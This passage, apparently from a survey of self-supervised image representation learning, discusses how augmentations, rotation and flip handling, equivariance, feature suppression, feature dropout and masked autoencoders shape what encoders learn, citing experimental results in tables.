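|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Spatial | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
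| Three default encoders joined | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| One of each joined | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Recognition benefits from spatial augmentation. On flowers, the appearance encoder did no better than an untrained network, which scored 0.21. Locating points on faces works better without spatial augmentation, and on 300W the appearance encoder did much better than the default recipe. The evidence that the two kinds of task need opposite augmentations comes mainly from faces, though. For body pose, the spatial and appearance encoders differ by less than the variation between test splits.

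Joining the representations of all three encoders gave the best average over the study's six tasks, 0.71 against 0.67 for the default encoder alone. Joining three default encoders gave 0.69, so about half of that gain comes from using more encoders. But on 300W the mix of augmentations clearly matters, since the joined default encoders reached only 0.52.

### Leave-one-out contrastive learning

Running three encoders is expensive. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, train one encoder with several projection heads, each of which outputs to its own embedding space. Their method, LooC, allows each space to ignore some alterations and record others. With rotation and colour jitter, a training step goes as follows:

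1. The program alters an image with a random rotation and random colour settings. This view is the query.
2. It makes three more views of the same image. View 0 has a new rotation and new colours, view 1 has the query's rotation but new colours, and view 2 has the query's colours but a new rotation.
3. The encoder represents all four views, and three heads map each representation into a general space, a rotation space and a colour space.
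4. In the general space, the loss pulls the query towards view 0, which rewards invariance to both alterations. In the rotation space, it pulls the query towards view 1 and pushes it away from views 0 and 2. In the colour space, it pulls the query towards view 2 and pushes it away from views 0 and 1.

If $E_j$ is the exponential of the similarity between the query and view $j$ divided by the temperature, the loss in the rotation space is

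$$-\log \frac{E_1}{E_0 + E_1 + E_2 + \sum_{\text{other images}} E}$$

The denominator includes the same image at other angles, so recognising the image isn't enough to keep the loss low. The encoder has to supply information about rotation to this head, even though the loss on the general space still favours ignoring rotation. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the idea to music by recording which augmentations each sample received.

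Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on orientation by training linear classifiers to tell whether an image was upright or turned by 90°, 180° or 270°. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Pretraining on ImageNet-100 | Rotation | Object class |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo without rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo, same rotation for both views | 45.5% | 78.1% |
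| LooC with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |
| Supervised | 72.3% | 83.7% |

Adding rotation as an ordinary augmentation lowered accuracy on the rotation test by 17.8 points and also lowered accuracy on object classes. LooC did better on the rotation test than an encoder trained without rotated images.

The third row shows that pressure towards invariance, the usual explanation for the drop in accuracy, can't be the whole cause. When both views always share a rotation, the loss no longer rewards the encoder for ignoring it. Recording it should even help the encoder find a view's partner. The program left half of the images upright, and if it turned the others by the three angles equally often, rotation alone would rule out two-thirds of the other images on average. Yet accuracy recovered by only 2.2 points.

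Xiao and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of input images doesn't easily solve the problem, but they don't establish the cause. A network trained only on upright photographs may produce unusual representations for rotated ones, which a classifier can easily detect. Training on rotated images would remove that clue even if both views shared the rotation. Alternatively, rotation may be unnecessary for matching two views of an image because the rest of the picture is usually enough. LooC's result fits the second explanation better, since its encoder also trained on rotated images but had to tell apart copies of one image that differed in rotation. No experiment in the paper separates the two explanations.

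The paper also tests recognition of 1,010 species from the iNaturalist collection, 200 kinds of bird and 102 kinds of flower. The flower classifiers had five labelled examples per class.

| Alterations with their own space | iNaturalist | Birds | Flowers | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MoCo) | 36.2% | 36.7% | 67.9% | 81.0% |
| Colour | 41.2% | 40.1% | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| Rotation | 40.0% | 38.8% | 70.1% | 80.2% |
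| Colour and rotation | 44.0% | 39.6% | 70.9% | 79.2% |

A colour space helped with birds and iNaturalist. On flowers, where one would expect colour to matter most, it added only 0.3 points, within the margin of error. Joining the outputs of all the spaces, instead of using the encoder's own output, raised iNaturalist to 46.1% but lowered flowers to 68.1%.

Not all of these gains come from the separate spaces. When Xiao and colleagues trained ordinary MoCo with colour, rotation and texture augmentations together, it reached 72.1% on flowers, the same as LooC with those augmentations. Much of the improvement on flowers therefore seems to come from adding the augmentations, perhaps because a rotated flower still looks like the same flower. On iNaturalist, LooC led by 41.7% to 39.5%. The researchers warn that such tables don't show how poorly ordinary MoCo would do on a task that required recognising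 rotation.

### Pictures with no right way up

A flower may still look natural when rotated, but a car doesn't. In *Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore treat an image's rotated copies as positives if the image has no clear orientation. Otherwise they treat the copies as negatives, which training pushes away from the original.

A network can sort images by whether they have a clear orientation, without using labels. It first learns to predict how far an image has been turned. It then trains only on images whose rotation it already predicts confidently, with an extra loss that widens the gap between confident and uncertain predictions. An image counts as having no clear orientation if the network remains uncertain, on average, over all four rotations. By this test, 12% of images in CIFAR-100 and 31% in Tiny ImageNet, a set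 of small photographs in 200 classes, have no clear orientation. Nobody has labelled the images for this by hand, so the true proportions are unknown.

| Treatment of rotated copies (MoCo-v2) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 62.74% | 34.33% |
| All positives | 57.18% | 30.76% |
| All negatives | 62.75% | 34.60% |
| Decided for each image | 63.18% | 35.78% |

Deciding how to use rotation for each image gave the highest accuracy, but only 0.4 to 1.5 points more than not using rotation. The method also treats an image as having no right way up whenever its own predictor can't detect one, even if a specialist could. Miyai and colleagues report only how well the encoders recognise classes, so it isn't clear how much the encoders' representations reveal about orientation.

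### Representations that change with the input

An encoder can also learn to respond to an alteration in a predictable way. Suppose that a representation of a mug has one part for the kind of object and another for the angle of its handle. If someone turns the picture by 90°, the first part should stay the same and the angle should change by 90°. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. An encoder $f$ is equivariant to a set of alterations if, for every alteration $T_g$ in the set and every input $x$,

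$$f(T_g(x)) = T'_g(f(x))$$

where $T'_g$ is a fixed change to the representation that depends only on the alteration. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ changes nothing.

In *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021) investigated which alterations an encoder should ignore and which it should record. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with crops alone, then added one alteration at a time, either as an ordinary augmentation or as a prediction task. Horizontal flips and greyscale worked better as augmentations. Rotations by multiples of 90°, vertical flips, shuffled quarters of the image, blur and inverted colours worked better as prediction tasks. They observe that the useful prediction tasks disturb the natural state of a photograph. For example, a street looks wrong upside down but usually looks normal when mirrored.

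Their method adds a small network that uses the encoder's output to predict which of four rotations the program applied. As in AugSelf, they add the prediction error to the usual loss with an adjustable weight. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024) expresses the general aim as maximising $I(A;Z)$, the information that the representation $Z$ holds about the alteration $A$. On CIFAR-10, ignoring rotation and predicting it gave results about eight points apart.

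| Treatment of rotation | SimCLR | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 86.3% | 86.1% |
| Predicted | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Half of the representation for each | 91.3% | 91.1% |

On ImageNet, the gain from predicting rotation was smaller, between 0.5 and 1.3 points after 100 passes through the data. Dangovski and colleagues acknowledge that successful prediction does not guarantee equivariance. A classifier may be able to predict the angle even from a representation that changes irregularly when the image turns.

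*EquiCaps* (Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues, 2025) builds the property into the loss more directly. Its network produces a 4×4 matrix for the pose of each thing it detects. Each training step takes two renderings of a 3D object in different poses, multiplies the matrices from one by the known rotation between the two poses, and penalises any difference from the matrices of the other. The researchers then tested what they could read from the encoders' representations. The supervised figures come from a separate network for each task.

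| Method | Object class | Rotation ($R^2$) | Colour ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 86.73% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| SimCLR with AugSelf | 87.44% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| EquiCaps | 83.24% | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Supervised | 86.45% | 0.77 | 0.99 |

EquiCaps matched the supervised network on rotation but kept almost no information about colour. Equivariance to one alteration doesn't preserve other distinctions. AugSelf came close on rotation and classified objects most accurately. EquiCaps had a clearer advantage when objects also moved around, predicting their position with an $R^2$ of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for AugSelf and 0.25 for plain SimCLR.

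### Left and right

Designers routinely include horizontal flips because most photographs look just as natural when mirrored. Flips are harmless for naming animals, but in medicine, an encoder perfectly invariant to them would represent a scan with a shadow on the left lung the same way as its mirror image, where the shadow is on the right.

Flips cause a more immediate problem when images come with text. *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (2023), a survey, warns that a flipped image may contradict a report that mentions the left lung. *SIGMA* (2026), which presents a tool that finds the edited part of a picture from a written editing instruction, suggests how often this might happen with ordinary images. In its four data sources, 5.7% of the instructions depend on left and right. Training flipped half of the images, so about 2.9% of the samples could have an instruction that named the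 wrong side. *SIGMA* then stopped flipping images with such instructions.

Sometimes the side is irrelevant to the task. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a network that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Left and right retinas are roughly mirror images, so the researchers flipped the right ones to look like left ones, which improved the predictions. Anyone who later needed to know which eye a photograph shows would have to check the patient's record.

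Encoders trained on images and captions can represent the difference between left and right even when their usual output ignores it. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) splits an encoder's representation into a part that stays the same when the image is mirrored and a part that reverses its sign. A probe on the sign-reversing part distinguished images from their mirror images at least 99% of the time. But the encoders' standard score for how well a caption matches an image performed at chance when used to choose between a photograph and its mirror image for a caption about left and right. This result is only weak evidence about the effects of training with flips, because encoders of this kind usually train with crops only.

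Newer models that answer questions about images often do get left and right correct. Their vision encoders divide an image into small patches and label each with a code for its position. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that mirroring these codes horizontally, with every pixel unchanged, reversed five models' answers to suitable questions in 83% to 96% of cases. Mirroring the position codes in the language part of the model reversed at most 2.5% of answers. The models therefore depend on the vision encoder's position codes to tell left from right.

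Comparing whole representations by similarity is much less reliable. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tested encoders on sets of four views, one of which showed an altered scene, and counted the view least similar to the others as the encoder's answer. When the altered scene was mirrored, CLIP (a widely used encoder trained on images and captions), DINOv2 and other transformers were right only 18% to 26% of the time, with chance at 25%. They did even worse when two objects had swapped places, so flips during training are unlikely to be the main reason for the errors. Differences in camera position probably affected similarity more than the change to the scene did.

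None of these measurements involves the side of the body in a scan. A hospital that wanted to rely on a frozen encoder to identify the side would need to test it on mirrored scans with known sides.

### Rotation and viewpoint in current encoders

Current encoders are far from invariant to rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared representations of images before and after rotation. Similarity fell as the angle grew in all the encoders tested, most steeply in DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (2026) extracted DINOv2's patch representations from altered images, moved them back to their original positions and used a linear probe to label the objects. If the representations had only moved with the image, the probe would have done as well as before. Its overlap with the correct labels, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 to 0.48 for images flipped upside down and to 0.46 for images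 turned by 90°. Shifting the image sideways, with the part that left one edge wrapping around to the other, made almost no difference.

Changes of camera angle do less damage, at least to DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) stored patch representations from photographs of objects at known angles, then labelled the patches of new photographs by finding the most similar stored ones. The stored photographs were 30° apart in the easiest test, while in the hardest they all came from one angle and the new ones were up to 90° away.

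| Encoder | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |

Lilova and colleagues suggest that training on several augmented views of an image makes the DINO encoders more stable. The comparison can't confirm this because the encoders they compare differ in training data and other details too. The comparison also lacks an encoder trained only with class labels, so it can't show whether the gap in viewpoint tolerance that Purushwalkam and Gupta found has closed.

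Recognising an object from a new angle is easier than telling it apart from its mirror image. Psychologists have long used this harder task, mental rotation, to study how people think about space. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested frozen encoders on it in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, using figures made of blocks, rotated words and rendered scenes of fruit on a table. Each pair of pictures showed either one object from two angles or an object and its mirror image. The researchers trained a small classifier on representations from every layer of each encoder to distinguish the two kinds of pair.

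CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 did better than an encoder trained with class labels, even though both DINO encoders were trained with horizontal flips. Training with flips therefore doesn't necessarily remove the difference between an object and its mirror image. In the hardest test, with block figures turned freely in space, only the largest version of DINOv3 succeeded, and only around its eighteenth layer. In the layers that did well, the representations of a block figure turning through a full circle formed a ring, a sign of equivariance even though the models weren't explicitly trained for it.

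A masked autoencoder failed this task at every layer, although masked autoencoders had scored highest in Igali and Shamoi's comparison of colour categories. An encoder that is good at one kind of detail may therefore be poor at another. Mason and colleagues suggest that reconstructing hidden patches doesn't capture the geometry the task needs, but a small classifier may also have missed information the encoder had captured.

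In most of the encoders, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the last layer. It was also considerably lower when the classifier received the encoder's single summary of the image instead of an average over its patches. Many users take only that summary from the last layer, so they may lose pose information that the encoder still holds a few layers earlier.

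## Digits pasted on photographs: features lost though no augmentation removed them

An encoder can also fail to learn a feature that no augmentation changes. Suppose two views of a photograph both show a small bird beside a large tree. If the tree alone is enough to match the views, also recording the bird does little to lower the loss. Researchers call it feature suppression when an encoder fails to learn one feature because an easier one already solves the training task. In the colour-histogram shortcut, for example, colour suppresses shape.

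Under the strict definition in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021), an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. Suppression is rarely that complete, so experiments usually measure it by how much accuracy a linear probe loses. Because every encoder ignores something, *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) defines suppression relative to a chosen set of target features.

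### A large digit suppresses a small one

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, made images that let them control the competition between features. In one experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other was between 20 and 80. They trained SimCLR with random crops as the only augmentation, then tested how well a linear probe could identify the 20-pixel digit when it appeared alone.

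| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Supervised | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

When the small digit appeared next to the largest one, SimCLR's features at temperature 0.2 identified it hardly better than an untrained network's. At temperature 0.05 they kept more information, but accuracy on the small digit still fell to 39.9%. The small digit was the same size in every row, so its size can't explain the drop. A large digit sometimes covers a small one, but the supervised network, trained with the same crops, still reached 99%. The presence of several objects doesn't explain the drop either, since SimCLR's accuracy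 stayed at about 99% with up to eight digits of equal size.

In a second experiment, the researchers pasted the same handwritten digit in nine places on each ImageNet photograph. As they increased the number of different digits, SimCLR's encoder got better at recognising digits and worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. A supervised network's accuracy on the objects hardly changed.

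The third experiment gave each image extra channels holding a random number, written in binary and identical at every pixel. The augmentations did not change these channels. With 15 bits there are 32,768 possible numbers, so in a batch of 1,024 images about 97% have a number that no other image shares. An encoder that reads the number can match a view to its partner almost every time without using the picture. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Larger batches make the number less distinctive, but Chen, Luo and Li estimate that offsetting 30 bits this way would require a batch of more than a billion images.

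A preliminary test with BYOL, a method that does not compare different images, showed the same problem. The random bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input and so has to learn more than what distinguishes one image from another. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic.

### Suppression at the lowest possible loss

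Better optimisation might not solve the problem, because an encoder can suppress a feature and still reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, as Robinson and colleagues prove in the limit of many negatives. Suppose that each of several independent features is spread evenly over a sphere, and that the encoder's outputs lie on a sphere of the same dimension. An encoder that outputs any one of these features and ignores the rest minimises the loss, because it gives both views of an image the same output and spreads its outputs evenly.

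This is consistent with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, by which the best encoder holds all the content. Their theorem applies to an encoder with exactly enough outputs for all the content, but the outputs in this construction have room for only one feature.

Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 SimCLR encoders, without colour distortion, on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to capture colour better but shape and texture worse, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more complete representation. The encoders differed in their temperature and in how hard their negatives were to tell apart, so the correlation doesn't show that training one encoder for longer would harm shape. High temperatures favoured colour, while low ones favoured shape and texture at colour's expense.

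To avoid this trade-off, they added a second loss that subtracts a small amount from the true partner's similarity and adds it to all the others. This makes it harder to pick out the partner using only the features the encoder already uses. Adding the loss improved accuracy on all three features at every temperature they tried. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, the $R^2$ for one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615.

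Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, examine which of the possible solutions training is likely to find. They prove for a linear model that the solution with the smallest weights drops a class feature in two situations. In one, the representation has too few dimensions for all the features, and the other features vary more than the class feature. In the other, the augmentations disturb the class feature slightly but leave many irrelevant features intact, and a larger representation doesn't help. They suspect that ordinary training favours simple solutions like this one, though this remains unproven.

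In one test on CIFAR-100 images with one random bit added, widening the network from 4 to 128 units, which also enlarges the representation, raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. Wider networks usually learn more anyway, so some of this gain may have nothing to do with suppression.

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) points out that Chen, Luo and Li, as well as Robinson and colleagues, demonstrated suppression by manipulating inputs. It is harder to say how often suppression happens in ordinary data. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) describes a related difficulty in automated microscopy, where valuable features may vary so little that a model can't distinguish them from the noise that augmentation adds.

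### Three objections to the invariance account

On the usual account, augmentations specify which differences an encoder should ignore, so a good augmentation never changes anything that a later task needs. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, raise three objections:

- Common augmentations change properties that people want encoders to keep. Colour helps identify birds, and brightness helps tell the time of day, yet standard recipes alter both.
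- Strict invariance to some augmentations would make an encoder useless. Repeated darkening turns any photograph black. If no darkening step changed the representation, a cat, a dog and a black square would all have the same one.
- Designers who wanted invariance to hue could convert every image to greyscale. They generally don't, because many tasks need colour.

The first objection shows that designers accept a compromise, but they may do so because they want invariance for some tasks and tolerate lower accuracy on others. The invariance account predicts the loss of accuracy on flowers under strong colour jitter.

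The second argument applies only to exact invariance. In practice, training darkens photographs by a limited amount, and an encoder can respond weakly to each step of darkening while still distinguishing a cat from a black square. The third argument is more persuasive, since converting images to greyscale would guarantee the invariance with almost no effort. But a designer might want an encoder that is less sensitive to colour but still detects it.

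The objections therefore rule out exact invariance as the aim, but they leave room for partial invariance. Ericsson and Gouk's measurements show that augmentations do make encoders less sensitive to the changes they involve. Tamkin and colleagues propose an additional role, which they call feature dropout: by destroying an easy feature some of the time, an augmentation keeps it from suppressing others. (A third explanation, that augmentations mainly enlarge the dataset, comes from work on DINOv2.)

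### Erasing a feature some of the time

Suppose the program pastes a digit onto a photograph and then removes it from each view independently with probability 0.3. Both views show the digit in 49% of positive pairs, so encoding it still helps to match them. In the other 51%, the encoder has to use the photograph to match the views.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this by pasting shapes, digits or letters onto CIFAR-10 photographs and removing them at different rates while training SimCLR. They did the same with spoken digits played over café, machinery or traffic noise. In all four cases, raising the removal rate improved recognition of the photographed object or the background noise, and at some rates the encoder learned both features well.

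Choosing what to remove requires knowing which feature is too easy. A viewmaker network, which Tamkin had developed with other colleagues, learns this during training:

1. The viewmaker receives an image and some random numbers and produces a pattern of changes to the pixels.
2. The program scales the pattern to a fixed budget and adds it to the image. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the budget allowed an average change of about 5% of the brightness range. Different random numbers give a second view.
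3. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the contrastive loss on these views, while the viewmaker adjusts its own to raise it.

The budget is too small to destroy a whole photograph but can be enough to obscure a digit. The viewmakers drew extra strokes on digits, squares around shapes and letter-like marks over letters. In sound recordings, they disturbed the frequency band that carries speech. To check how often this erased the overlay, the researchers altered single images 1,200 times each and had another classifier identify the overlay in each version. The classifier's probability for the right answer clustered near zero and near one, so the viewmaker tended either to destroy the overlay or to leave it readable. SimCLR's hand-designed augmentations did not produce this pattern.

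The table gives linear-probe accuracy after training with each kind of augmentation.

| Images | Photograph, viewmaker | Photograph, hand-designed | Overlay, viewmaker | Overlay, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 84.5% | 86.2% | – | – |
| With shapes | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With digits | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| With letters | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

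With digits, the viewmaker did better than the hand-designed augmentations on both tasks, although it often destroyed the digit. It did slightly worse on plain photographs. With letters, it scored 2.9 points lower on the photographs but 2.8 points higher on the letters. Adding digits still lowered its score on the photographs by 15 points, compared with 27 for the hand-designed augmentations. Some of that drop may be due to digits covering parts of a very small picture, which a supervised network trained on the same images could have revealed.

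The results for sound changed between versions of the paper. In the 2022 preprint, encoders recognised spoken digits over background noise with 60.8% accuracy after training with the viewmaker and 10.1% after training with spectral augmentations, which mask bands of frequency and time. Guessing among ten digits gives 10%. In the 2023 published version, the figures are 71.3% and 64.6%, so the viewmaker's lead shrank from 51 points to 7. For spectral augmentations on background noise alone, the preprint reported 32.6%, about what guessing among three kinds would give, but the published version reports 100%. The original runs therefore probably had a fault, and the later figures are the ones to use. They still fit the feature-dropout account, because adding noise to the speech lowered accuracy by 32 points with spectral augmentations and by 21 with the viewmaker.

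To test whether erasing the overlay mattered, the researchers prevented the viewmaker from changing pixels around it. Accuracy on the photographs fell from 79.8% to 26.0% with shapes, from 69.3% to 50.7% with digits and from 71.9% to 23.2% with letters. Shapes and letters had random colours, which may have identified images much as the random bits did. Accuracy on the letters themselves also fell, from 96.9% to 71.8%, and the paper suggests that a letter's colour suppressed learning of its identity. These drops are the most direct evidence for feature dropout, but they could also have occurred because a viewmaker that can't alter the overlay has to direct its changes at the photograph, which makes the photograph harder to learn.

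These experiments used small networks (ResNet-18), and the overlays are artificial. The published version adds CelebA, a set of real photographs of faces labelled for 40 attributes, such as a smile or blond hair. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.509 with the viewmaker and 0.334 with SimCLR's augmentations. The viewmaker showed the same destroy-or-preserve pattern for over two-thirds of the attributes. The advantage extends beyond pasted digits, but this comparison can't establish that feature dropout caused it. For example, SimCLR's colour changes may be poorly suited to recognising hair and make-up.

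### A linear model of competing features

Tamkin and colleagues also analyse a model simple enough to show how one feature slows the learning of another. Each input consists of $K$ blocks of random numbers, one for each feature. In block $k$, only one direction, $\mu_k$, carries the feature. If $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the blocks in two views of an input, then

$$\mu_k^\top v_k = \alpha_k\,\mu_k^\top u_k + \sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;\xi$$

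where $\xi$ is fresh random noise and $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. At $\alpha_k = 1$ both views contain the same value of the feature, and at 0 they have nothing in common. All other directions are independent noise.

The encoder has one weight vector $\theta_k$ for each block and outputs $\theta_k^\top u_k$. It learns a feature by turning $\theta_k$ towards $\mu_k$ or $-\mu_k$. The angle between $\theta_k$ and the closer of the two determines how often the best linear classifier gets the feature's sign wrong: 50% of the time at 90°, 25% at 45° and never at 0°.

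Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to a view's true partner. For small weights, the average push that turns $\theta_k$ towards its feature is roughly proportional to

$$\alpha_k\,(1-p)$$

A feature that correlates strongly across views therefore gets a stronger push and tends to be the first one the encoder learns. Once it makes matching easy, $p$ approaches 1 and the push on every other feature weakens. For a weak feature with $\alpha_k = 0.25$, the push is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 if an easy feature has raised $p$ to 0.95. If noise on the easy feature lowers $p$ to 0.5, the push on the weak one is 0.125, ten times as strong.

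According to the paper's theorem, adding any amount of noise to one feature during a single, sufficiently small training step gives any other feature a higher expected alignment than the same step without noise. This holds if the encoder has already partly learned the noisy feature, has not yet learned the other feature well, and has small weights.

The researchers simulated longer training with one weak feature, with a correlation between 0.125 and 0.5, and 50 dominant features with a correlation of 1. They trained one set of runs for 150 steps without noise, and in the other set they added noise to all the dominant features after step 50. The noise made the encoder learn the weak feature considerably faster and only slightly impaired its learning of the dominant ones. The effect was smaller when they added noise to fewer features or started with fewer dominant ones.

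Each feature in this model has its own output, so features don't compete for space in the representation, and the model can't capture the kind of suppression that Xue and colleagues attribute to small representations. Features compete only by making the matching task easier. The model also uses steady noise, whereas viewmakers tend to either destroy a feature completely or leave it readable.

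## Masking in images, signals and text

A contrastive loss does little to make an encoder learn more features once it can match views with the ones it has. Masked pretraining rewards an encoder for recording something in the visible part of an input only if it helps predict a hidden part. Designers choose how much to hide and in what pieces, which affects which features help with that prediction.

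### One step of a masked autoencoder

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced the version for images that much later work builds on, usually called MAE. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high divides into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. A training step goes as follows:

1. The program picks 147 patches (75%) at random and removes them, which leaves 49.
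2. The encoder receives only the 49 visible patches, each with a code for its position, and turns each into a list of numbers.
3. The program fills the 147 gaps with copies of a learned placeholder, also with position codes.
4. A smaller network, the decoder, takes all 196 entries and predicts the pixels of the hidden patches.
5. The program computes the squared error on the hidden patches and adjusts both networks to lower it.

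If $x_i$ is the list of 768 pixel values in patch $i$ (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) and $\hat{x}_i$ is the prediction, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$L = \frac{1}{147} \sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

After training, users discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

The proportion of hidden patches is high because neighbouring patches resemble each other. If only a few were hidden, the network could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures. Words carry more meaning than patches, and the language model BERT typically hides only 15% of them.

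Masked autoencoders need little augmentation besides masking. In He and colleagues' tests, a linear probe on ImageNet reached 65.7% accuracy with no other augmentation, 73.5% with random crops and flips, and 71.9% when they added colour jitter. Unlike in SimCLR, jitter doesn't train the encoder to ignore colour, because the visible patches and the patches it must reconstruct come from the same jittered picture.

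### A switch on a plain wall

Suppose the visible patches show a wall of brightness 0.8, and in one image in ten, a dark switch plate of brightness 0.2 exactly fills a hidden patch. Nothing in the visible patches shows whether the plate is there, so the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the possibilities, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The decoder therefore predicts a slightly dim wall with no switch. An average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6² ≈ 0.03 remains, whatever information the encoder keeps.

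In a quarter of training steps, the switch is in a visible patch. Recording it doesn't lower the loss in those steps either, unless it helps predict other patches. The encoder therefore gets no benefit from recording an object that fits within one patch and doesn't help predict the others. But the loss doesn't penalise recording such an object, so some trace of it may survive in the representation.

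Larger objects fare better because the model can use their visible patches to help predict the hidden ones. An object that covers four patches is partly visible and partly hidden in about 68% of steps. But on average only three of its patches are hidden, which is 2% of the patches in the loss.

An object's weight also depends on its contrast, since halving a difference in brightness divides its squared error by four. He and colleagues tried a variant that subtracts each hidden patch's mean from its pixels and divides by their standard deviation. Then a faint scratch on an otherwise uniform patch counts as much as a bold one, but so does faint camera noise. The target also no longer includes the patch's overall brightness. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 73.5% to 73.9%, and scores for locating objects in everyday scenes rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but neither result measures the effect on small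 or faint objects separately.

### Details with little variance

Details that barely affect the reconstruction error can be important for recognition. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) ranked the directions of variation in images by the share of pixel variance each explains. They then trained classifiers on Tiny ImageNet images filtered to keep only some of these directions. Accuracy was 45% with only the top directions, which explain 90% of the variance, and 55% with only the bottom directions, which explain 20%.

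An autoencoder learns the highest-variance directions in the data first and the lowest-variance ones far more slowly, which may be why masked autoencoders keep improving for so long during training. Consistent with this, He et al. found that linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3% when the decoder had to predict only the 96 largest principal components of each patch.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the encoder has learned the useful details. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a label-based loss to one of each pair. For the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

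In an analysis of a linear model, adding Gaussian noise to every pixel made no difference to later classification, whatever the task. Whether masking helped depended on the data and the shape of the mask. It helped on CIFAR-100, but on handwritten digits without backgrounds it made classification worse unless the mask hid single pixels. Choosing a good mask therefore requires some knowledge of the later task, as choosing good views does in contrastive learning.

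### How much to hide, and in what pieces

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, offer a theory of how the mask determines the kind of feature an encoder learns. They assume that each image is generated by high-level factors, such as the kind of object, which determine lower-level ones, such as the texture of its parts, which determine the pixels. They prove that for each mask there is a smallest set of factors that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts share. Under further assumptions, including that the network has the right number of outputs for these factors, a masked autoencoder recovers exactly this set.

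If the program hides only a small piece of a dog's fur, the texture of the surrounding fur is enough to fill the gap. If it hides most of the dog, the visible pieces may have little in common with the hidden ones except that they belong to the same dog. But if it hides nearly everything, the theory predicts that low-level factors become important again, because the visible part is too small to reveal the high-level ones.

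Kong and colleagues tested this by training masked autoencoders with different proportions of each image hidden. In the table, a higher shape bias score means that a classifier relies more on shape and less on texture.

| Proportion hidden | ImageNet, linear probe | Locating objects | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 30.5 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 53.6% | 32.4 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 60.1% | 34.9 | 0.25 |
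| 75% | 67.4% | 39.7 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 37.2 | 0.20 |

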